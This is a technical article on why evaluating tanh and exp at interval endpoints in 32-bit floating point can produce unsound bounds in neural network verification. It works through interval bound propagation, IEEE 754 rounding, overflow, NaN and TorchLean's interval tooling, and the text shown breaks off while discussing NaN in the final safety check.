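# Why evaluating tanh and exp at interval endpoints does not give sound bounds in neural network verification

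## Intervals, rounding and what a verifier's bound must contain

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained neural network behaves as intended on every input in some set. Many verifiers (the programs that search for such proofs) work with intervals. They find a lower and an upper limit for each number the network computes, then reason only about those limits. The verifier may miss a proof if an interval is wider than necessary, and it may prove something false if the interval leaves out a value the network can reach.

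Neural networks often contain the functions exp and tanh (the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1). Both are increasing, so in exact arithmetic their values at the two ends of an interval bound them over the whole interval. Computers round these values, and the rounded values need not enclose the true ones. The discrepancy is tiny, around the eighth significant digit in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, and whether it counts as an error depends on what the interval is meant to contain.

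### What a verifier proves

The usual example is an image classifier, which takes in pixel values, computes one score (a logit) per class and returns the class with the highest score. Small, well-chosen changes to the pixels can change the answer, so we want a guarantee that no such change exists near a given image. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses the standard definition, under which a network is robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if every input x′ within distance ε of x gets the same class as x.

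Failing to find an adversarial example by attacking a network does not prove that none exists. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a handwritten eight on which a strong attack, with 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, found no change of at most 0.1 per pixel that altered the network's answer. Exhaustive search then found such a change, which made the network read the image as a two.

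A proof has to cover all such images at once. Gowal and colleagues write the claim as one inequality per rival class y:

z_y − z_true ≤ 0 for every input in which no pixel has moved by more than ε,

where z_y is the rival's score and z_true the score of the correct class. The exact maximum of the left-hand side is expensive to find. An upper limit on it will do, provided that it really is an upper limit.

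*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes a verifier as an algorithm that answers true, false or unknown. A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever it answers true, and complete if it answers true whenever the property holds. An incomplete verifier can still be useful, because the answer "unknown" does not mislead anyone. An unsound verifier can answer true when the property fails, so it lacks the guarantee that is a proof's only advantage over a test.

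### Carrying a box through the layers

Interval bound propagation finds an upper limit of this kind with about as much computation as running the network twice. It starts with a box, made of one interval [x_i − ε, x_i + ε] for each pixel, and passes it through the network layer by layer. The set of values that a layer's neurons can take may have a complicated shape, so the method replaces it at each layer with a box that contains it.

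Most layers begin with an affine step, which multiplies the inputs by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector b. If the incoming box has midpoint μ and radius r, the outgoing one has

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is W with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The signs drop out of the radius because a negative weight only swaps which end of an input interval pushes the sum up. Take a neuron that computes 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5, with x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The midpoint is 2(0.5) − 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.3, the radius is 2(0.1) + 0.1 = 0.3, and the neuron's value before activation lies in [1.0, 1.6].

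Then comes the activation, a fixed function that the network applies to each neuron separately. For an increasing continuous function f the exact-arithmetic rule is

f([a, b]) = [f(a), f(b)].

Because f is increasing, a ≤ x ≤ b implies f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b). The interval [f(a), f(b)] is therefore an enclosure, meaning that it is guaranteed to contain every value f takes on [a, b]. If f is also continuous, it takes every value between f(a) and f(b) somewhere on [a, b] by the intermediate value theorem, so no smaller enclosure exists.

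In the example, tanh(1.0) = 0.761594… and tanh(1.6) = 0.921668…, so rounding each to the nearest four-decimal number gives an output interval of [0.7616, 0.9217]. This interval is not an enclosure, because rounding moved the lower end inwards and excluded the values from tanh(1.0) up to 0.7616. Rounding moved the upper end outwards, which does no harm. The same error can occur in binary arithmetic, where it is harder to see.

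Papers rarely say much about the activation step. Gowal and colleagues call it "trivial" for tanh, the sigmoid and ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero). *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for physical simulations, also calls it "trivial". *Learning Quasi-LPV Models and Robust Control Invariant Sets with Reduced Conservativeness* (2025), a control theory paper, applies the endpoint rule to exp of a network's output as well. All of this is correct over the real numbers.

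At the last layer, the verifier subtracts the lower limit of the correct score from the upper limit of each rival's score. If every result is at most zero, the verifier has proved robustness. The test can fail for a robust network because separate intervals don't record how values depend on one another. Suppose the correct score is 1.1h and the rival's is h, where h is the neuron above. The correct score is always higher, since the difference 0.1h is positive, but the separate intervals, about [0.84, 1.01] and [0.76, 0.92], overlap. Gowal and colleagues reduce this loss of precision by combining the final affine layer with the difference before they bound it.

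### The fundamental theorem of interval arithmetic

A theorem by Ramon Moore justifies chaining such steps. *P1788*, a draft standard for interval arithmetic (Pryce and Keil, 2012), defines the range of a function over a set as the set of values the function takes there. It defines an interval extension of a function as a rule that takes in intervals and returns an interval containing the function's whole range over them. In its version of the theorem, replacing every operation in an expression with an interval extension of that operation gives an interval extension of the whole expression.

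The proof is by induction. At any point in the input box, each variable's value lies in that variable's interval. If the values of some sub-expressions lie in their intervals, then the next operation, being an interval extension, returns an interval that contains the next value. The final interval therefore contains the final value for every point in the box. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) uses the same argument for neural networks. It presents a framework for defining, running and verifying networks inside the theorem prover Lean 4. The framework represents a network as a graph of operations, and the soundness of the whole graph follows from a local rule for each operation, by induction in the order of evaluation.

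The theorem also guarantees that the computed interval equals the exact range if every variable occurs only once in the expression and every operation returns its exact range. In 1.1h − h, the variable h occurs twice, so the guarantee does not apply and the computed interval can be wider than the exact range.

The first part of the theorem applies only if every operation satisfies its hypothesis. If the interval for one tanh is even slightly too small, the theorem no longer guarantees the bounds of any later layer. The final bound may well still be correct, because later steps often overestimate by far more than a rounding error. Pryce and Keil credit Moore with seeing that outward rounding, which rounds the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, keeps the theorem true on a real computer.

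### Binary32 and its rounding modes

The format in question is mostly binary32, also called float32. It is the default number type in PyTorch and TensorFlow, the main machine learning libraries, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out. Its definition is in IEEE 754, the floating-point standard of the engineers' institute IEEE. In the current edition, IEEE (2019) gives the format's ordinary numbers the form

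(−1)^s × 2^e × m,

with a sign s, an exponent e from −126 to 127, and a significand m between 1 and 2 that has 24 binary digits. The sign takes one bit of storage and the exponent eight. The remaining 23 hold the significand, whose leading digit is always 1 and needs no storing. (Zero, infinities and some very small numbers have encodings of their own.)

The gap between neighbouring numbers in this format, called the unit in the last place or ulp, is 2^(e−23), so it doubles at each power of two. It is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ between 1 and 2, and half that between ½ and 1, where many tanh values lie. From 2^24 = 16,777,216 upwards the gap is at least 2, so the format cannot represent odd integers.

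The exact result of an operation usually falls between two neighbours, and a rounding mode determines which of them the computer returns. The default, round to nearest, picks the closer one and breaks ties in favour of the neighbour whose last binary digit is even. Its error is at most half an ulp, in either direction. Rounding toward −∞ always picks the lower neighbour and rounding toward +∞ the upper, so the error can approach a full ulp but its direction is certain. These two are the directed modes that outward rounding needs. (IEEE 754 has a third, toward zero.)

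The number 1/3 lies between the neighbouring binary32 numbers 11,184,810/2^25 ≈ 0.33333331 and 11,184,811/2^25 ≈ 0.33333334, and is closer to the upper one. If a program divides 1 by 3 under round to nearest and uses the result as both ends of an interval, the interval does not contain 1/3. Outward rounding uses the two neighbours as the ends, so the interval contains 1/3.

IEEE 754 requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to be correctly rounded, which means that the computer must return what it would get by computing the exact result and rounding it once. Two conforming machines therefore return the same bits for these operations.

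The IEEE standard does not require correct rounding for exp or tanh in general. It recommends ("should") rather than requires ("shall") that programming languages provide these functions. A version that claims to conform to that part of the standard must be correctly rounded, but an ordinary system or vendor math library need not claim this. Brisebarre, Hanrot and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correctly-rounded evaluation of a function* that a future edition should require correct rounding for a core set of these functions. The GNU and LLVM libraries are already adding correctly rounded functions, as Zimmermann (2026) reports in an August notice, *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*. Where a function is not correctly rounded, the last digit or so of the result depends on the library.

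Pryce and Keil's draft, by contrast, requires an interval library to supply exp and tanh, with the basic condition that each returned interval contain the function's range over the input interval. This is a weaker requirement than correct rounding, because a library can meet it by returning a slightly wider interval when the correct rounding is uncertain.

### Real range and computed range

So far "every value the neuron can take" has had two meanings, and they come apart as soon as anything rounds. Let f be the exact mathematical function, and let f̂ be a particular program that computes it in floating point. Over an input interval [a, b],

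- the real range is the set of all f(x), for real numbers x in [a, b];
- the computed range is the set of all f̂(x), for floating-point numbers x in [a, b].

The computed range is a finite set that can change when the same network is run with a different library or number format.

A single addition is enough to separate the two. Add 1 to 2^24 in binary32. Both inputs are exact, so the input intervals are single points. The true sum is 16,777,217, an odd number beyond 2^24, which the format cannot represent. It lies exactly halfway between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, and round to nearest resolves the tie to 16,777,216. The real range is therefore the single number 16,777,217, and the computed range is the single number 16,777,216. Three reasonable ways of bounding the sum give three different intervals:

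| How the verifier bounds the sum | Interval | Contains the real range? | Contains the computed range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 64-bit arithmetic, where the sum is exact | [16,777,217, 16,777,217] | yes | no |
| In binary32, rounding both ends to nearest | [16,777,216, 16,777,216] | no | yes |
| In binary32, with outward rounding | [16,777,216, 16,777,218] | yes | yes |

The first row may be surprising, because the verifier bounds the mathematical sum perfectly and the network running in binary32 still produces a number outside the bound. The difference is only 1 in 16 million, but it becomes large relative to the result if a later layer subtracts 2^24. Szász and colleagues use this example, in which 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, evaluated from left to right, is 0 in binary32 and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

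They call a verifier theoretically sound if it correctly bounds the exact network, and practically sound if it correctly bounds what the deployed network computes. They say existing verifiers aim for theoretical soundness, and even those that carefully handle their own rounding do so to bound the exact network. Murray similarly distinguishes rounding when the network runs from rounding in the certifier's own arithmetic. A certifier that calculates in exact fractions deals only with the second. To account for the first, Murray keeps the analysis over the real numbers and adds a separate bound on how far the floating-point outputs can differ from the exact ones.

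Outward rounding covered both ranges in the table because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If the lower end of an interval is at or below the true sum, then the lower end rounded down is at or below the true sum rounded in any mode. The same holds for the upper end rounded up, with the order reversed. Szász and colleagues prove a corresponding result for longer sums: the interval contains both the exact and the computed value as long as the verifier adds the terms in the same order and format as the network. If the verifier uses a different order, the interval may miss the computed value.

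This argument fails at its first step for exp and tanh, because it assumes that the program returns the true value rounded in some mode, and math libraries are not required to do so. Murray's theory excludes tanh and the sigmoid for a related reason, since it covers only activations, such as ReLU, that floating-point arithmetic evaluates without rounding. An interval around the exact values of tanh, rounded outward by one neighbour at each end, contains the real range but can miss the output of a library whose error is larger than that. Endpoint evaluation instead uses the library's own values at a and b as the limits. The resulting interval contains the computed range if the library's tanh never decreases as its input grows, but it contains the real range only if the errors at both ends happen to point outwards.

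## tanh and exp evaluated at the endpoints in 32-bit arithmetic

TorchLean, the framework for verifying networks inside Lean, includes a small program that prints endpoint evaluation beside rigorous bounds. TorchLean's *Arb vs IEEE32Exec interval tutorial* opens with two lines of NumPy that do the equivalent endpoint evaluation, setting the limits −0.5 and 0.5 as 32-bit numbers and taking the tanh of each. The comment on the second line is "common quick check, not a rigorous enclosure".

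Both endpoints of this interval are exact in binary32, tanh is increasing, and any decent library computes it to about seven correct digits. If the library rounds correctly, the box for this interval contains every value tanh takes on it. The box for the interval from −0.25 to 0.25 misses some values of tanh even with correct rounding.

### The four rows of the tutorial

For each function and input interval the tutorial prints four rows.

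The first is an interval from Arb, a library that returns proven bounds. According to TorchLean's *Arb oracle (python-flint) integration*, Lean sends the limits to an outside Python process as decimal strings to avoid losing digits. The process returns a midpoint, a radius and a power of ten, all as integers. Lean does not prove that Arb computed them correctly, so this row relies on trusting Arb.

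The second row is endpoint evaluation in IEEE32Exec, a bit-level model of binary32 arithmetic that TorchLean defines in Lean. TorchLean's *Deterministic transcendental functions (exp, log, tanh, sinh, cosh)* describes the model's fixed algorithms for exp and tanh. These algorithms return the same bits on every platform, but the results may not match those of any real processor or library.

The third row shows endpoint evaluation with Lean's ordinary Float32 type, whose tanh comes from compiled code outside the prover. Of the four rows, it is the closest to the NumPy lines. The fourth row is Arb's interval with the lower limit rounded down and the upper limit rounded up to binary32.

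The first and fourth rows are enclosures if Arb is correct. The second and third rows, included for contrast, come from TorchLean's module *Comparison helpers for executable interval demos*, which describes its endpoint function as "intentionally not a sound transcendental interval rule in general". The module can also convert any finite binary32 number into an exact fraction and check whether one interval contains another, so nobody has to judge containment from rounded printouts.

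The label of the second row is easy to misread because IEEE32Exec also has a sound interval type, which rounds outward for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. George and colleagues confirmed that this type keeps the true sum 1 + 2^−24, which rounding to nearest loses. For the tanh in the second row, the program only applies the model's tanh to each limit, without rounding the results outward.

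### Six values rounded to nearest

If a library always returns the binary32 number closest to the true value, we can check by hand whether a box is an enclosure. We multiply the true value by the power of two that brings it between 2^23 and 2^24. At that scale, neighbouring binary32 numbers are consecutive integers, so the digits after the decimal point show which way the value rounds.

| True value | Multiplied by | Result | Nearest integer | Direction |
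|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−1) | 2^25 | 12,343,985.69 | 12,343,986 | up |
| exp(1) | 2^22 | 11,401,300.35 | 11,401,300 | down |
| exp(2) | 2^21 | 15,495,973.78 | 15,495,974 | up |
| tanh(0.25) | 2^26 | 16,436,213.21 | 16,436,213 | down |
| tanh(0.5) | 2^25 | 15,506,078.73 | 15,506,079 | up |
| tanh(1) | 2^24 | 12,777,429.66 | 12,777,430 | up |

A lower limit is safe if it rounds down, and an upper limit is safe if it rounds up.

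For exp on [0, 1], the computed lower limit is exp(0) = 1, which is exact. The computed upper limit is 11,401,300/2^22, or 2.7182817459, while e is 2.7182818285. The interval [1, 2.7182817459] therefore misses the top of the range by about 8.3 × 10⁻⁸, roughly a third of the gap between neighbouring binary32 numbers there. Real inputs in [0, 1] within about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of 1 have outputs above the computed limit. The only binary32 number among them is 1 itself, since the next one down is 6 × 10⁻⁸ away, but that is enough to make the interval unsound because it must contain the output for every input up to and including 1.

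On [−1, 1], the computed bounds for exp are wrong at both ends. The lower bound, exp(−1), rounds up and is about 9 × 10⁻⁹ too high, and the upper bound, exp(1), is too low, as it is on [0, 1]. On [0, 2] the computed bounds are sound because exp(2) happens to round up. The bounds therefore fail on [0, 1] but hold on an interval twice as wide because of how the endpoint values round, not because exp is harder or easier to bound there.

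For tanh on [−0.25, 0.25], the upper limit rounds down by about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x) and round to nearest treats positive and negative numbers alike, the lower limit moves towards zero by the same amount, and the box misses both ends of the true range. On the tutorial's interval, [−0.5, 0.5], the box encloses the true range with about 8 × 10⁻⁹ to spare on each side, but only because the limits happen to round outwards. The value tanh(0.5) lies 0.73 of the way from one 32-bit number to the next, compared with 0.21 for tanh(0.25), so it rounds up.

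Rounding up keeps an upper bound sound but can make a lower bound unsound. In binary32, tanh(1) rounds up, so it is still a valid upper bound for tanh on [−1, 1]. But the neuron in the earlier example had a pre-activation interval of [1.0, 1.6], where tanh(1) is the lower bound. Rounding to four decimals cut off the bottom of that neuron's range, and rounding to binary32 also does so, by 2 × 10⁻⁸.

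### What the programs returned

In the first version of the TorchLean paper, from February 2026, George and colleagues included a table of such checks, since removed, showing whether each endpoint box contained Arb's interval. With the runtime Float32 type, the box for tanh on [−0.5, 0.5] contained Arb's interval and the box for exp on [−1, 1] did not, as the arithmetic above predicts for a correctly rounded library.

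With IEEE32Exec, however, the tanh box failed. Arb's interval may be slightly wider than the real range, so a failed check does not by itself prove that a true value is missing. In this case the formula accounts for the failure. TorchLean's *Executable IEEE-754 binary32 (IEEE32Exec)* defines

tanh x = s · (1 − 2/(exp(2|x|) + 1)),

where s is the sign of x. Let x be 0.5, and suppose that the model rounds exp(1) correctly and every later step to nearest:

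1. exp(1) becomes 11,401,300/2^22, slightly too low.
2. Adding 1 gives 15,595,604/2^22, with no further error.
3. Dividing 2 by this gives 9,024,176.84/2^24, which rounds to 9,024,177/2^24.
4. Subtracting from 1 gives 7,753,039/2^24, which is the same number as 15,506,078/2^25.

The true value of tanh(0.5) is 15,506,078.73/2^25, but the computed result is 15,506,078/2^25, which is too low by 0.73 of the gap between adjacent 32-bit floats. The output interval computed for inputs in [−0.5, 0.5] is therefore too narrow by about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at each end.

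A more accurate exp would not fix this. The quotient in step 3 lies between ½ and 1, where binary32 numbers are multiples of 2^−24, so the final difference is also a multiple of 2^−24. The correctly rounded answer, 15,506,079/2^25, is not a multiple of 2^−24, so a program that follows this formula in binary32 can't return it. The documentation describes these functions as deterministic but does not claim that they are correctly rounded.

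In units of 2^−25, the upper limit in this example should be just above 15,506,078.73 for Arb, 15,506,078 for IEEE32Exec, and 15,506,079 for a correctly rounded runtime. The fourth row should also give 15,506,079 if Arb's interval is narrow enough. The fourth row's limit comes with a guarantee that the third row's lacks, even when the two are equal.

### No nonzero input gives an exact value

Zero is the only input at which the true value of exp or tanh is itself a binary32 number, so the result at every other input has to be rounded.

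To explain why a computer can only approximate tanh and exp at an endpoint, we need a statement about individual values. The usual explanation, which *GPU-accelerated generation of correctly-rounded elementary functions* (2012) also gives, is that these functions are transcendental, but a transcendental function can still have values that a computer represents exactly. For example, 2^x is transcendental, and 2^3 is exactly 8. *The table maker's quantum search* (2026) mentions a similar exception, the base-2 logarithm, which is exact at whole powers of two.

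In its simplest case, the Lindemann–Weierstrass theorem states that if x is algebraic and not zero, then e^x is transcendental. A number is algebraic if it solves some polynomial equation with integer coefficients, not all zero, and transcendental otherwise. Every fraction p/q is algebraic, since it solves qx − p = 0.

Every finite floating-point number is an integer times a power of two, and so a fraction. If x is a nonzero floating-point number, e^x is therefore transcendental. In particular it is not a fraction, so it cannot be a floating-point number. For tanh, write t = tanh x and solve for the exponential:

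e^(2x) = (1 + t)/(1 − t).

The left-hand side is transcendental because 2x is a nonzero fraction. If t were algebraic, the right-hand side would be algebraic too. So t is transcendental, and in particular it is not a fraction.

Suppose the input interval is a single nonzero number x. No floating-point format can represent the exact value of tanh(x) or exp(x), so endpoint evaluation returns a different number, and the computed bounds always exclude the exact value. This happens even with a correctly rounded library, and in 64-bit or 128-bit arithmetic as well as 32-bit. Higher precision reduces the error but never eliminates it. Such intervals occur, for instance, when a verifier holds one input fixed and the network applies exp to it directly.

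On a wider interval, the theorem implies that the computed value at each nonzero endpoint lies either strictly inside or strictly outside the real range. The box doesn't show which, because rounding removed the digits needed to tell.

To determine which way to round, a program has to compute more digits, and sometimes a few extra are not enough. *The table maker's quantum search* describes bad cases in which the digits after the rounding position are a long run of zeros or ones, so a small approximation error could move the value across a rounding boundary. The table maker's dilemma is the question of how many digits are enough. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) points out that for directed rounding, these boundaries are the floating-point numbers themselves. Since exp and tanh never equal a floating-point number at a nonzero floating-point input, every such run ends, and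 a program that keeps adding digits will eventually determine which way to round.

Number theory also limits how close exp can come to a floating-point number, and therefore how much precision is needed to round it correctly. Brisebarre and Hanrot (2026), in *Integer points close to a transcendental curve*, cite a result by Khémira and Voutier that gives an explicit lower bound on the distance between e^β and α, for algebraic α and nonzero algebraic β. They consider the resulting limits on precision far too pessimistic and use a computational method instead. For the 128-bit format, which has a 113-bit significand, they proved in a few days on a single processor thread that exp of an input between ¼ and ½ always differs from the nearest representable number by at least 2^−1244 times the gap between neighboring representable numbers. This bound is still extremely cautious. They also note that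 information about exp carries over to the hyperbolic functions.

### How often a wider box fails

When both ends are nonzero, the box encloses the range only if the lower value rounds down and the upper value rounds up. If each rounding direction were an independent fair coin toss, the box would enclose the range a quarter of the time, exclude one end half the time, and exclude both ends a quarter of the time.

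The computed bounds are more likely to be sound on some intervals. If one end is zero, the function's value there is exact, so only rounding at the other end matters, as with exp on [0, 1]. For tanh on an interval symmetric about zero, rounding moves both bounds outward or both inward, so the box encloses the true range half the time and excludes both endpoint values the other half. Exp lacks this symmetry, and there is no simple relation between the directions in which exp(a) and its reciprocal exp(−a) round.

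These figures are a heuristic. Rounding is not random, and a given input rounds the same way every time. For inputs of ordinary size the coin is probably a fair picture, since the digits after the 24th show no obvious pattern. Close to zero it is a bad one, and it fails in opposite directions for the two functions:

- For small x, tanh x is about x − x³/3. If x is positive and at most 1/4096, the difference from x is less than half a gap, so tanh x rounds to x itself, which is slightly too large. The endpoint box for [−x, x] is then [−x, x], and it is always an enclosure.
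- If x is positive and below 2^−25, exp(x) and exp(−x) both round to 1. The endpoint box for [−x, x] is then the single number 1, and it always misses both ends.

About 45 per cent of positive binary32 numbers lie below 1/4096, so drawing intervals at random from the list of bit patterns would give a quite different failure rate from drawing them from the activations of a trained network.

With that caution, the estimate suggests that for ten tanh neurons with unrelated, asymmetric input intervals of ordinary size, the chance that all ten endpoint boxes are enclosures is (1/4)^10, or about one in a million. A verifier that bounds a whole network by endpoint evaluation will therefore probably violate the hypothesis of Moore's theorem somewhere, even if slack in other layers keeps the final bounds sound.

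### Moving each end by one number

Moving the computed lower limit down to the next binary32 number and the upper limit up to the next one fixes the problem. IEEE32Exec provides the functions nextDown and nextUp for this. Correct rounding to nearest does not fix the problem, since every row of the table of six values already assumed it.

Moving each limit outward by one 32-bit number raises the upper limit for exp on [0, 1] from 11,401,300/2^22 to 11,401,301/2^22, or 2.7182819843, which is above e. The lower limit drops from 1 to 0.99999994, which is unnecessary but loosens the bound by only 6 × 10⁻⁸. For tanh on [−0.25, 0.25], the limits become ±16,436,214/2^26, which contain the true values of ±16,436,213.21/2^26. The limits for tanh on [−0.5, 0.5] were already wide enough, and each also moves outward by one 32-bit number.

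Write f̂ for the program and f for the exact function, as before. The general argument needs one assumption, which is that at both ends the true value lies between the two neighbours of the computed value. Then for every x in [a, b]

nextDown(f̂(a)) ≤ f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) ≤ nextUp(f̂(b)).

The two inner inequalities hold because f is increasing, and the outer two are the assumption. If the assumption holds at every floating-point input in the interval, the widened box also contains the computed range, even if the computed results are not always increasing. If f̂(x) were above nextUp(f̂(b)) for some x below b, the next floating-point number below f̂(x) would be at least nextUp(f̂(b)), and so at least f(b). By the assumption, f(x) would then also be at least f(b), which is impossible because f is increasing. The same reasoning works at the lower end.

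Correct rounding is more than enough to guarantee the assumption, but less accurate results can also satisfy it. At tanh(0.5), the error of IEEE32Exec is 0.73 of the gap between adjacent floats, which is still small enough for one step to correct. One step may not correct an error larger than a gap, or a slightly smaller error if the computed value is a power of two, because the gaps below a power of two are half as wide as those above it.

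Whether the assumption holds depends on the program. TorchLean's *FP32 interval enclosures* proves that the true exp and tanh lie within half an ulp of the computed value, but only in a proof model called FP32, where the computed value is by definition the real one rounded once. The theorems don't apply to a library that computes tanh some other way. TorchLean's *Floating Point Semantics* likewise says that a library's documented accuracy "does not automatically become a Lean theorem".

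*Verifying ε-Differential Privacy Bit by Bit* (2026), a paper on floating-point errors in privacy software, names two projects outside Lean, RLIBM and CORE-MATH, that supply correctly rounded binary32 functions. Both support several rounding modes. If a function is correctly rounded in the directed modes, a verifier can round the lower limit down and the upper limit up, without any further widening. For exp on [0, 1], this gives [1, 2.7182819843], the narrowest enclosure binary32 allows.

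### A theorem about real numbers

The appendix of the TorchLean paper lists rules for passing intervals through each kind of operation. For an increasing activation f, the rule is to apply f to both endpoints. George and colleagues give ReLU and exp as examples and describe all the listed rules as sound, but the documentation of their comparison module describes endpoint evaluation of such functions as not sound in general. Both descriptions are right because f stands for a different function in each.

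In the appendix, f is the mathematical function, and f(a) and f(b) are its exact values, so the one-line proof for increasing functions applies. The comparison module replaces f(a) with f̂(a), the output of a program. The inequality f̂(a) ≤ f(x) does not follow from the proof, and in binary32 it is false for tanh at a = x = 1.

We could instead read the rule with f̂ in every position. It then describes only the computed range, and it holds if f̂ never decreases. This is always true in the FP32 model, but for a library someone has to prove or test it.

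The endpoint rule holds for ReLU whether it refers to exact or computed values, because ReLU involves no rounding. For exp, the rule requires exact values that no floating-point format can represent, except at zero. A table that lists exp and ReLU on the same line makes the rule look equally safe to code for both.

Recomputing the bounds may not expose the error. In TorchLean's design, an outside tool may supply the box for each neuron, and a checker in Lean recomputes it from the preceding layer's boxes and compares the two. If the tool and the checker both evaluate tanh at the endpoints with the same rounding, they get the same box, which omits the same values at one end, and the comparison succeeds.

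## Overflow, underflow, saturation and NaN in exp and tanh

On the wide intervals considered so far, rounding cut less than one gap off an end of the real range. For inputs of larger magnitude, endpoint evaluation can miss the whole range of a wide interval, because both computed bounds round to the same value, which the exact function never takes.

| Function and input interval | Endpoint box | Real range | Outward-rounded box |
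|---|---|---|---|
| tanh on [10, 20] | [1, 1] | 1 − 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ to 1 − 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ | [1 − 2^−24, 1] |
| exp on [89, 90] | [+inf, +inf] | 4.5 × 10³⁸ to 1.2 × 10³⁹ | [M, +inf] |
| exp on [−210, −200] | [0, 0] | 6.3 × 10⁻⁹² to 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | [0, 2^−149] |

M is the largest finite binary32 number, 2^128 − 2^104, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The smallest positive binary32 number is 2^−149, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

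### Where the thresholds lie

The largest binary32 number below 1 is 1 − 2^−24. Under round to nearest, any true value above the midpoint 1 − 2^−25 becomes 1. Since 1 − tanh x = 2/(e^(2x) + 1), this happens when

e^(2x) > 2^26 − 1, that is, x > ½ ln(2^26 − 1) ≈ 9.011.

The largest finite float32 number is M = 2^128 − 2^104, and the next would be 2^128 if the format had one more exponent. Round to nearest returns +inf once the true value reaches the midpoint between the two, so exp(x) overflows when x exceeds ln(2^128 − 2^103) ≈ 88.723. A positive value below 2^−150 rounds to zero because it is closer to zero than to 2^−149, the smallest positive float32 number, so exp(x) underflows to zero when x is below −150 ln 2 ≈ −103.97.

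With a correctly rounded library, all three endpoint boxes describe the computed range exactly. For example, the program returns 1 for every input from 10 to 20, so a verifier that uses the endpoint box could report that tanh(x) ≥ 1 on that interval. This bound holds for the program's output, but the exact value of tanh(x) is less than 1 at every input.

Moving each limit outward by one binary32 number still produces an enclosure in all three cases. In TorchLean's bit-level model the number after +inf is +inf again, so the overflowed box becomes [M, +inf]. The box for tanh becomes [1 − 2^−24, 1 + 2^−23], and the box [0, 0] becomes [−2^−149, 2^−149]. Because tanh never exceeds 1 and exp is never negative, the verifier can lower the upper limit for tanh to 1 and raise the negative lower limit for exp to 0, which gives the boxes in the table.

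The result of an overflow also depends on the formula the library uses. TorchLean's formula for tanh divides 2 by exp(2|x|) + 1, so when the exponential overflows, the quotient is zero and the result is 1. The formula (exp(2x) − 1)/(exp(2x) + 1) instead divides infinity by infinity for x above about 44.36. This gives NaN ("not a number"), the value floating-point arithmetic returns when an operation has no meaningful answer.

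### One operation later

Suppose the next operation takes the logarithm of exp on [−210, −200]. The exact result is [−210, −200], but both computed endpoints of exp have underflowed to zero, so the computed interval is [−inf, −inf]. Taking the reciprocal instead gives [+inf, +inf], while the true values run from 7.2 × 10⁸⁶ to 1.6 × 10⁹¹.

The correct box, [0, 2^−149], also needs care because it contains zero, where neither operation is defined. A library can return no result, or it can exclude zero and return everything below about −103.28 for the logarithm. That range contains the true values but omits their lower limit of −210.

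Rump (2012), in *Interval Arithmetic over Finitely Many Endpoints*, treats this as a fault in the choice of endpoints. Under the usual convention, an interval is a set of real numbers, and an infinite endpoint means the interval is unbounded on that side. The interval [+inf, +inf] therefore contains no real numbers. If a verifier treats it as the empty set, every property holds vacuously and the proof succeeds.

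Rump replaces infinity as an endpoint with "huge", which stands for all real numbers beyond the largest finite endpoint. A second new endpoint, "tiny", stands for positive numbers too small to represent. With these endpoints, the box for exp on [−210, −200] excludes zero, so its logarithm is defined. The scheme also allows intervals that stop just short of 1, so the inverse of tanh can be applied to them.

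Rounding tanh x to exactly 1 can also make bounds on its derivative, 1 − tanh²x, unsound. George and colleagues bound such derivatives for networks that approximate solutions of differential equations. On [10, 20], evaluating tanh at the endpoints in single precision gives a derivative of exactly zero, though the true derivative at 10 is about 8.2 × 10⁻⁹. Rounding the tanh bounds outward gives a derivative interval from 0 to about 2^−23, which contains the true derivative.

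Infinite limits can also turn into NaN. If two neurons both compute exp on [89, 90], their difference lies between −7.7 × 10³⁸ and 7.7 × 10³⁸. Interval subtraction computes the new lower limit as the first neuron's lower limit minus the second's upper limit, and the new upper limit as the first's upper limit minus the second's lower limit. With the endpoint boxes, both are inf − inf, which is NaN. With the outward-rounded boxes, they are M − inf = −inf and inf − M = +inf, which is a correct interval but doesn't constrain the difference.

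Even a correct box can produce NaN in the affine step. The midpoint and radius of [M, +∞] are both +∞, so subtracting the radius from the midpoint gives NaN. Working with the two endpoints directly avoids this, but a weight of zero can still produce NaN, because IEEE 754 defines 0 × ∞ as NaN. Zero times any real number is zero, so an interval library has to treat this product as a special case, as Rump points out.

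Softmax turns scores into probabilities by dividing each exp(z_i) by the sum of all the exponentials. If two scores both lie in [89, 90], each exact probability is between about 0.27 and 0.73, but the endpoint boxes give infinity divided by infinity. With outward-rounded boxes, the quotient is [0, +inf], which the verifier can narrow to [0, 1].

Programs usually avoid the overflow by subtracting the largest score from every score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. George and colleagues test two versions of log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the softmax denominator. The direct version can overflow or return NaN where the shifted version stays finite. A verifier can subtract 90 from both scores, so that each exponential lies between 1/e and 1. The bounds on the quotient are then about 0.18 and 1.36. Rewriting the probability as 1/(1 + exp(z₂ − z₁)) recovers the bounds 0.27 and 0.73, because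 z₁ and z₂ each occur only once.

### NaN in a safety check

In IEEE 754 arithmetic, every ordered comparison with NaN is false: NaN is neither greater than 0, nor less than 0, nor equal to it. Let u be the upper limit of a rival's score minus the correct score. A programmer could write the final test, that u is at most zero, in two ways:

- If u > 0, return "unknown"; otherwise return "proved".
- If u ≤ 0, return "proved"; otherwise return "unknown".

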